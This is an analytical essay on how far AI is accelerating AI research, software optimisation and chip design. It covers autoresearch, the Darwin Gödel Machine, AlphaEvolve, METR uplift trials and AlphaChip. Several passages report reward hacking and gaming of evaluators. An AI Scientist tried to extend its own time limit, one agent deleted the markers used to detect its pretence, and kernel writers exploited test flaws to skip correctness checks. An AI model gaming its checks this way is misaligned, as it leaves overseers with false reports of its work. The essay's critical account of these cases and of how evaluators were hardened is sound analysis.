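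As a run went on, the agents' scores rose and their solutions became less novel, as did those of human contestants. Novelty was not reliably linked to performance. The agents' solutions were more novel than medal-winning human notebooks but performed worse. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that agents can explore beyond what people have tried but can't turn this into better results.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The medal-winning notebooks were written after each contest closed, when their writers could already study the leading entries, so it's not surprising that they stuck to familiar methods. The study also counts a method as novel if it is missing from one contest's notebooks, so an agent could qualify by borrowing a standard method from another branch of machine learning. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the study doesn't test the models that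 solved open mathematical problems in late 2026.

Training by trial and error has produced clearer discoveries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, most of them from the researchers involved. In one, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go over 40 days by playing against itself, rediscovered the opening patterns that people had refined over thousands of years. It then abandoned some of them for previously unknown ones, which professionals now study. Dharna and colleagues take this as evidence that reward-driven AI can create new knowledge. But success in Go, as in formal proof, is easy to check, and AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games.

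### Agents that run their own experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small system in which an AI agent experiments on the code that trains a language model. The agent changes the code, trains a small model for five minutes on one GPU, and measures its pretraining loss. It keeps the change if the loss is lower and undoes it otherwise, then tries another. It can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

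Karpathy ran a larger version for about two days on nanochat, a training program he had already spent a long time tuning by hand. The agent tried around 700 changes, about 20 of which helped. It found, for instance, that one part of the attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor and that Karpathy had chosen poor settings for the AdamW optimiser. All of the helpful changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. A second round the same month cut it to 1.65 hours, a further 8%.

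The gains therefore continued for at least one more round and carried over to a somewhat larger model, unlike many of the candidates in Lion's search. Karpathy said the changes were not groundbreaking research, and most corrected settings or oversights. They are optimisations, like the imaginary company's faster kernel. The experiment did not use the better training program to improve the agent itself.

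The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, modifies its own code. It is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The system starts with a simple coding agent and keeps an archive of versions. In each round, it picks a version from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version studies a record of its own failures and edits its own code. If the edited version can still write code, it takes a programming test and joins the archive. The system keeps weaker versions because one of them may lead to a better design several steps later.

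After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. It improved less and its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents. The comparison resembles the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng proposed.

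The language model inside the agent never changed, however. The successful edits gave it better tools, such as a way to view part of a file, and had it produce several solutions and choose among them. These changes also helped when the researchers swapped in other models, but they can only bring out abilities that a model already has. Newer models made a larger difference. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 80% of a standard set of SWE-bench problems. The eighty rounds, which cost about $22,000, were too few to show where the gains would have levelled off.

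The AI Scientist, first released by the Japanese company Sakana AI in 2024, covers more of the research process. It proposes an idea in machine learning, searches for earlier work, writes and runs the experiments, and produces a paper, which an automated reviewer scores. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers by an improved version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough to be accepted, though workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The paper reported that a method for helping networks combine familiar concepts had not worked.

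*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in 2026, gives a full account of the system. The automated reviewer gave higher marks to papers when the system used newer language models or had more compute for each paper. Quality was therefore still rising, but the increase came from models that other companies had built, and the system's own papers did not make it a better researcher. Because the test measured the quality of the papers, it doesn't show whether any of the findings would improve a large model.

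All these systems rely on automatic scores, which an agent can satisfy without doing what the researchers intended. When an early version of The AI Scientist ran into its time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer pretending to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation produces both the discoveries and the exploits. If so, stronger agents will need better scoring methods as well as more chips.

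### Felt and measured speed-ups

The agents in these experiments worked alone, but people do much AI research with the help of agents. For that research, the relevant measure is labour uplift, or how many times faster researchers work with AI. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask them, but a METR trial showed how misleading such answers can be.

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

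METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that this time the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which would often have been the ones where AI helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

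Agents also made working time harder to record, because programmers would start on something else while an agent worked. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, and its interviews support this. But the interviews rely on self-reports, which were misleading in the first trial. The 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about current models, though it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of their speed.

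A newer design avoids some of these problems. It gives all participants the same task, so nobody can hold back tasks, and randomly assigns them an older or a newer model, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the result compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it comes from a single task with a clear score, the kind of work at which agents are strongest.

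### Choosing problems, judging vague results and paying for large runs

In nearly all of these experiments, a person chose the problem and decided what counted as success. Companies divide the work in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

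It is difficult to test whether an AI could choose research problems well because a project's value may take years to become clear. The full importance of attention, for example, became clear only after the transformer. A fair test would also have to estimate what the rejected projects would have achieved. Expert ratings of research proposals are quicker, but they measure how good an idea looks to experts, who may be wrong about the most unusual ideas.

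Ordinary work also involves results that no script can score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The investor Ramez Naam made a rougher comparison using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. According to Faisal, Naam found that models could complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The exact ratios mean little because real tasks and test tasks differ in many ways, but gaps this large are a reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any researcher's job.

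Large training runs are harder for outside testers to study. The experiments described here used between one and a few dozen GPUs, whereas a leading company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run. Evidence about research at that scale has to come from inside the companies, and much of it stays secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

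Expensive experiments also require a different way of working. Karpathy's agent could fail in about 680 of 700 tests because each test took only minutes. If each had taken a day, the same search would have needed almost two years. A researcher with only one large run has to predict from small experiments which changes will still help at that scale, and decide partway through whether a strange result is a bug, bad luck or a reason to stop.

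## AI-found software improvements already in use

Several companies now train or run their AI with code that an AI helped to write. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It searches for better programs much as AutoML-Zero did, except that a language model, Gemini, proposes the edits. Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, so an AI has improved the software it runs on. Google has published enough figures to show how much one such improvement can help.

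### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with a few other good programs and their scores.
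3. The language model proposes an edit, usually a block of old code and the new code to replace it.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with quick tests to weed out failures.
5. The program goes into the database with its scores, and the cycle repeats.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two versions of Gemini: Flash, which was faster and made many proposals, and Pro, which was more capable and made fewer but better ones. Its database keeps a varied set of programs for the same reason that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its weaker versions. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues made the model start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier edits, and also when they used only a small language model.

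DeepMind had built similar systems before AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor (2022) learned by trial and error to find methods for multiplying matrices. AlphaDev (2023) found short sorting routines the same way, and some of them are now in a widely used C++ library. Neither system used a language model. FunSearch (2023) did, but it could change only one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from the model. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals.

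The results depend heavily on the evaluator, because it is the only part of the loop that checks whether an idea works. The language model can make many bad proposals for every good one without harm, as long as the evaluator rejects them. But if the evaluator has a flaw, the search will reward programs that exploit it and build on them in later rounds. Writing a good evaluator can be slow. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid answers. AlphaEvolve is also of little use for problems that a computer can't score.

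### What Google has gained from it

One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a rule for Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so the idle capacity goes to waste. Borg ranks the machines that have room for a job and picks the one with the highest score. AlphaEvolve's rule for the score is short:

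score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the same fraction for memory. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use the same share of each free resource. Engineers tested the rule in a simulator, on recent workloads not used in the search, and then introduced it everywhere. Google has since measured that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute.

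AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by speeding up a matrix multiplication kernel. Such a kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve developed a new rule for choosing the size on half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers commonly need, and tested it on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the transformer's attention mechanism. In addition, AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips.

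These are all optimisations, but AlphaEvolve also produced something closer to an invention. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better method that works with ordinary numbers and extends to larger matrices. AlphaTensor had found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve developed a search program through 15 rounds of edits, and that program found a method that takes 48.

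Outside mathematicians have checked this result and built on it. The original version needed complex numbers, but within weeks Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) published one that uses only fractions. In March 2026 the same three published *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, which reduces rounding errors. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets 47 or fewer multiplications as the next challenge. The practical benefit is small because the method saves only one multiplication in 49, about 2%, and needs extra additions. Gemini's faster kernel doesn't use it, since the new tiling rule changed only how the chip divides up the work.

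Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, lists further uses. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to discard from a full cache, a job that had taken people months. Google's Spanner database writes 20% less extra data because of AlphaEvolve's improvements, and its ideas for compilers reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. That gain is far bigger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's code much more thoroughly.

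Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because only Google and its customers can measure what happens in their data centres. But outsiders have tested the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The most that one faster part can save

Judging by Google's two percentages for the Gemini kernel, further improvements to it could save little more than 4% of the original training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of the original time, or 18.7% less. If this shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 1/18.7 = 5.3% of the run. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 5.3%, and AlphaEvolve has already saved one percentage point of that.

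The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the saving is

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The saving never exceeds *f*, however large *s* becomes. The same limit applied to the imaginary company's kernel, but its *f* was much larger because the kernel took 40 of 100 days.

There is a limit to how fast a kernel can run, because a chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) uses these limits to calculate the shortest possible time for 235 kernel tasks on an Nvidia chip. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a set baseline and 1 if it reaches the shortest possible time. The kernels written by the paper's AI agent had a median score of 0.732, so they typically beat the baseline but could still be made faster, up to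 the calculated limit.

Better scheduling is a one-time gain too. If a company's fleet of computers doubles every year, it grows by 0.7% in 365 × log₂(1.007) = 3.7 days, so Borg's new rule keeps the company 3.7 days ahead of where it would have been. The rule continues to recover 0.7% of capacity as the fleet expands, which is worth a lot of money, but it doesn't make the fleet expand any faster.

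Google's engineers also chose the kernel and the scheduler as targets, and AlphaEvolve did not go on to look for the next bottleneck by itself. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and write that they take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The 2025 evidence therefore shows an AI improving the systems it runs on without runaway growth.

### AI-written kernels at Meta, Google and OpenAI

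Meta uses AI-written kernels in the models that choose which advertisements people see. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the system that writes them, which searches through many versions of a kernel and looks up technical documents about Meta's own chips that weren't in language models' training data. The system takes hours to optimise a kernel for each kind of chip, while an expert takes two to eight weeks. Some of its kernels run up to 17 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine learning library, though those versions are easier to beat than an expert's hand-tuned kernels. The kernels speed up advertising models and not the language model that wrote them, so they don't directly help the AI improve itself.

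Meta's engineers point out that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes existing optimisations obsolete. AI will therefore not run out of kernels to improve, but part of that work is only redoing old optimisations for new chips.

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a Google system in which several agents plan, write, test and time kernels for TPUs. On eight production kernels for which human experts had also written versions, the agents' kernels were on average 2.32 times as fast as the reference code and the experts' 2.02 times, making the agents' about 15% faster than the experts'. In a wider set of 50 tasks, the same language model produced a correct kernel for only 10 when it had 100 independent attempts at each and no feedback from the chip. With feedback and five parallel searches, it solved all 50, though 16 of its kernels were no faster than what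 Google's standard compiler produces automatically.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes an AI-generated kernel entered in a contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems. The kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as the baseline. The best entry in the track for people working with agents reached 1.68 times the baseline speed.

OpenAI has used its models to improve the software that serves them to users. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, analysed weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among a chip's computing cores, which made the model generate text over 20% faster. Three months later, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten production kernels by itself. These rewrites and other kernel work cut the cost of serving the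 model by 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that guesses the next few words so that the large one can check them all at once. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, supervised its training and dealt with hardware failures. This made text generation more than 15% more efficient. The AI designed and trained part of the system it runs on, which goes further than tuning a kernel. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and the company does not estimate what its engineers would have achieved without the model.

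### A hundredfold speed-up that exploited the test

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, claimed that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the AI had exploited a memory flaw in the test, which in a number of cases let it skip the check for correct answers. Sakana apologised, repaired the test and began to revise its results, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

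A flaw in KernelBench, a popular set of kernel tasks, shows how easily this can happen. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains that the test ran a reference program to get the right answer, then ran the new kernel. The new kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that did only part of the calculation would then pass, and would look fast because it skipped the rest. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also lists kernels that do nothing and programs that include a new kernel but never use it.

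In January 2026 the start-up Wafer's *Case Study* described a kernel with an apparent 104-fold speed-up that was reading garbage from memory. The kernel had passed every check until Wafer added one for whether it gave the same answer each time. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for gaming the test.

Testers have responded by making the evaluator harder to fool. In MaxKernel, one agent writes the tests before the search begins, and the agents that write the kernels can't change them. Hardware limits also help, because a kernel that appears to run faster than the chip allows must be skipping work. Google's scheduling gain is more trustworthy than a benchmark score because Google measured it across its data centres after deployment, where a trick that worked only in the simulator would have recovered no computing capacity.

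### Whether many small gains can become a large one

OpenAI acknowledges that each of its improvements may look limited but argues that they "compound". Its example shows only that they multiply, which is a weaker claim because it doesn't require either improvement to make the other easier to find. A 20% cut in cost is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much compute, and a 15% gain in efficiency to having 1.15 times as much. If the two don't overlap, their combined effect is equivalent to having about 1.44 times as much.

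The savings from two kernels in the same training run add rather than multiply, because each kernel takes up its own share of the time. About 19 kernels that each took as much time as Gemini's would fill the whole run, and making all of them 1.23 times as fast would make training 1.23 times as fast. Improvements in different layers do multiply, as the imaginary company's kernel and training method did. The limit on how much time one kernel can save therefore doesn't limit AI-found improvements in general, especially if AI also finds better training methods.

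Compounding also requires that better models find more improvements, and some evidence suggests they do. AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, and OpenAI's models went from writing load-balancing rules in April to redesigning a draft model in July. But OpenAI may also have given the newer model more chips, more help or more promising targets.

A company could test whether better models are better at improving its training code by giving each new model the same old copy of the code and no hints from engineers. If newer models found the same savings sooner and then stopped, the code would have little left to improve. If they found much larger savings, they would be better at improving it.

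The company would also need to track the total multiplier from AI-found changes in each generation of models, measuring it on whole training runs, counting the compute spent on the search, and estimating what its engineers would have found anyway. Successive multipliers of 1.05, 1.03 and 1.02 would suggest that the gains were running out, while 1.05, 1.08 and 1.13 would suggest that earlier gains were helping to produce later ones, provided the company had not assigned more people and chips to the search. Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time could be the first entry in such a series, but its 2026 announcement did not include a second.

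## AI in chip design and the time new hardware takes

A company can switch to a faster kernel as soon as its engineers approve it. A better chip takes much longer, because people have to design it, manufacture it and install it in large numbers. AI now speeds up parts of the design, and start-ups have reported agents that did nearly all the design work for small processors. How much this could speed up AI itself depends on how much of the time needed for a new chip is spent on design.

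### How a chip comes to exist

Engineers begin with the architecture, deciding what the chip should be good at, how many arithmetic units and how much memory it needs, and how data moves between them. They then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks like ordinary code. Software translates the description into millions of small standard components, and the layout step places each one on the silicon. Verification, which checks that the circuits do what they should, continues throughout. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out.

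The factory turns the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. Machines shine light through the masks to pattern a disc of silicon, layer by layer in hundreds of steps, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Another plant usually then cuts the disc into chips, tests them and packages them.

The table gives rough durations for a large new chip. The design stages overlap, and the times vary widely.

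| Stage | Rough duration | Where AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–6 months | Agents compare designs in simulation |
| Circuit description | 6–12 months | Language models write and simplify circuit code |
| Verification | 9–18 months, alongside the other design stages | Agents write tests and trace bugs |
| Layout | 3–9 months | Search programs position the components |
| Manufacture and packaging | 4–6 months | AI speeds up the software that simulates printing |
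| Installation | Weeks in an existing data centre, 1–3 years for a new one | Agents write kernels for the new chip |

According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the whole process takes 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip, involves hundreds of engineers and costs well over $400 million. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending. While software bugs can be fixed with an update, fixing a bug in a chip may require another tape-out, which can cost tens of millions of dollars.

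### AlphaChip

The best-known use of AI in chip layout is Google's AlphaChip. It does macro placement, the positioning of a chip's large blocks, or macros. A circuit may have a handful of macros or thousands, and many are blocks of memory. Bad positions lead to long wires, which slow signals and waste power.

AlphaChip places one macro at a time, like a player making moves in a board game, and learns by reinforcement learning:

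- The state consists of the circuit's components and connections, the positions chosen so far, and the next macro to place.
- An action puts that macro on one square of a grid.
- The reward is zero until the last macro is in place. A conventional program then positions the small components, and AlphaChip receives a reward of −(*W* + *λC* + *γD*).

*W* is the estimated length of the wires, *C* measures how many wires need the same space, and *D* measures how crowded the components are. The constants *λ* and *γ* set how much *C* and *D* count. Google first trained the system on 20 blocks from its TPUs so that it could apply what it learned to new ones.

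The formula is only a stand-in for the chip's real speed and power use, which take far longer to calculate. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a placement's quality also depends on power delivery and electrical effects, and that AlphaChip needs a lot of trial and error to learn.

Google's researchers published the method in *Nature* in 2021. According to Communications of the ACM (2023), they claimed it produced layouts fit for manufacture in under six hours, while the strongest alternative took months of intense work. Google used it for that generation of TPUs and, according to the research summary *AlphaChip*, for three more. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google also used it for Axion, its general-purpose processor.

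### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics doubt that AlphaChip beats older software. The most detailed test is in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The team rebuilt AlphaChip at the University of California, San Diego, and in their first results it did no better than existing methods.

AlphaChip's lead researchers, Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, replied with Google's Jeff Dean that the test was unfair. They said the San Diego group had skipped training the system on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped before the system had finished learning. They also said some of the test circuits used outdated technology.

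Cheng and colleagues then revised their study. They used Google's own code, added computing power and dropped the outdated circuits. They also routed all the wires instead of relying on estimates. On three public processor designs, AlphaChip's layouts needed 15%, 44% and 9% more wire than those from Cadence's commercial tool. Simulated annealing, a 1980s method that tries random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them, beat AlphaChip on two of the three. AlphaChip beat the human layout on one, by less than 1%.

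The weak point of the comparison is still the training on earlier chips, which outsiders cannot repeat because Google has not released the TPU blocks it used. Cheng and colleagues list the effect of that training as an open question, and the six hours did not include the time spent on it. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the chip design researcher Igor Markov argues that the *Nature* paper withheld essential steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it.

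The dispute has also reached the courts and the journals. Google declined to publish a critical internal study by its engineer Satrajit Chatterjee and dismissed him in 2022. He then sued, and Mirhoseini and Goldie reject his allegations. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in 2023, investigated, and in September 2024 replaced the warning with an addendum that supplied some of the missing details. Markov's article now has a notice too, because its publisher is investigating his disclosures.

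As of 2026, Google had not published results on public test circuits, and no peer-reviewed independent study had reproduced its claims. "People cannot say the claims are wrong", the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Communications of the ACM, but Google could have published the evidence. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what a commercial tool would have produced, and the public tests suggest that they may not be.

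### AI's contribution to chips from Google and OpenAI

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, the search system that sped up Gemini's kernel, had also improved an arithmetic circuit that Google's TPU chips use for matrix multiplication. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve rewrote its Verilog code to remove unnecessary bits. After checks confirmed that the new version still gave the right answers, Google included it in an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues also reported that ordinary design software, which runs later in the process, found the same saving independently.

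A year later, Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Dean said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The announcement doesn't give the size of the saving or make clear whether this is a different circuit from the one in 2025. Either way, people had decided what the circuit should calculate, and AlphaEvolve found a more efficient way to calculate it.

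OpenAI designed Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models, with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reported in June that the chip had taken nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the completed design is sent for manufacturing. It believed this was a record for such a chip and said its own models had sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratories and tested the chip, put the time at about 16 months, counting from the first hiring for the project in mid-2024.

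AI seems to account for only a small part of the speed. In an interview reported in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the models started with components that engineers had already optimised and used a lot of compute to search for better settings. This search made the components smaller and took weeks off the schedule.

Jalapeño is a working chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the comparison systems, on three models with published weights. OpenAI ran the tests on a public benchmark and used the chips' official power ratings. AI also helped program the finished chip. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

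### Processors designed by agents

Other systems have worked on whole processors, though most of the results exist only in simulation. Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor, where Krishna and colleagues work, produced a complete processor layout in 12 hours from a 219-word brief. The brief specified a simple processor that works in five steps, like an assembly line, and uses the existing RISC-V instruction set.

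The agent wrote a proposal, reviewed it and coded each part. Then it ran test programs on its design and on Spike, a simulator of a correct RISC-V processor, and compared the results. In one test, the third value went to the wrong place. The agent traced the mistake to a jump in the program. A processor of this kind fetches the next instruction before it knows about the jump and then has to discard that instruction, which this design failed to do.

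The finished design reached a simulated clock speed of 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz in the brief. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. No factory could make the processor as it stands, because its layout follows ASAP7, a set of manufacturing rules that academics wrote for research. A five-step processor is also a textbook design, so the project tested engineering skill more than invention. A second version of the agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours, according to an entry in the bibliography of *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI-driven hardware design.

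Some AI agents' designs have run on physical chips called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the circuit code, while a person set the goals and suggested major changes such as executing several instructions at once. The start-up Architect Labs announced in August that its AI had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, and the company says it outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie describes the project as still "a prototype and a projection". The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reports that the company expects to send some AI-generated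 designs for manufacture (tape-out) in 2026, but nobody has independently verified this.

Mirhoseini and Goldie have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to design better chips and then use those chips to build better AI. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that it trained from scratch, a variant of the one behind its chip design platform. For its size, the model did very well on a programming test. Programming skill is useful for writing circuit code, but the test result isn't evidence that the platform produces better chips.

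### Could an AI have invented the GPU or the systolic array?

A systolic array is the grid of multipliers inside a TPU. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described it in the late 1970s and named it after the heartbeat because data move through the grid in regular pulses. At each pulse, every unit multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes numbers to its neighbours. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 units, so the chip could fetch a number from memory once and use it 256 times. This reuse saves a lot of energy, because fetching a number can take far more energy than multiplying it.

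There appears to be no reinvention test for hardware like the one that Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran for algorithms. The work of AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve doesn't count as one, because someone had already decided what each circuit should do. A program that refines a layout can compare two versions by the length of their wires, but choosing an architecture also requires deciding how to compare the designs. According to *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims*, a convincing claim for a new architecture has to specify, among other things, the programs it will run, the older design it should beat and the limits it must respect.

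The closest thing to a test is Frostbite, a processor that Architect Labs announced in November 2026. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes how people picked 25 test programs, and agents with no starting design had to find an architecture that ran them efficiently. The agents read research papers, modelled several candidates and settled on interaction nets, a 1990 idea that represents a program as a web of connected nodes and runs it by rewriting pairs of nodes. The rewrites don't interfere with one another, so the chip can do many at once without complex circuits to work out which operations are independent.

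The team deleted its 141-page specification after the first circuit design showed that many of the numbers in it were physically impossible. Groups of agents then proposed changes and tested them on a software model of the chip. In the final simulation, Frostbite was 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional core. The agents had tuned the design on ten of the programs, and on the 15 they had not seen, it was 3.83 times as efficient. TechSpot notes that the conventional core was modest and that existing software for ordinary processors won't run on Frostbite.

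Frostbite is evidence that agents can pick an unusual principle from the literature and turn it into a detailed design. The agents did not invent interaction nets, just as Google's engineers did not invent systolic arrays for the TPU. An AI that knew 1970s electronics might well have found the systolic array if asked for a chip that multiplies matrices with as few memory fetches as possible. A simulator can count the fetches, so a search could identify the better design.

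The GPU would have been harder to invent as a chip for AI, because nobody was looking for one. Nvidia built it for games and then made it easier to program for other purposes, and researchers later discovered how well it suited neural networks. An AI designing for the software of 1999 would have had little reason to favour neural networks, though it might still have invented the GPU to draw games faster, as people did. To design it for AI, it would have had to predict which programs would be important over a decade later, and no current test measures that ability.

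### Why hardware improves slowly

Much of the wait for Jalapeño fell outside design. Sixteen months from mid-2024 puts the tape-out in late 2025, and OpenAI planned to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026. If those dates are 13 months apart, the nine months of design made up only about 40% of the time from initial design to first use, and an AI that designed the chip instantly would have left the other 60%. The first chips also add little computing power compared with the millions already in use. Forethought estimates that factories can start printing a new design within weeks but need about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

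Each generation of the chip design loop therefore currently takes a year or more, even with much faster design. Companies can shorten the interval between chips by starting the next one early. The gaps between the first four TPUs were 27, 15 and 15 months, according to IAPS. But engineers who start early cannot use everything they would learn from the previous chip.

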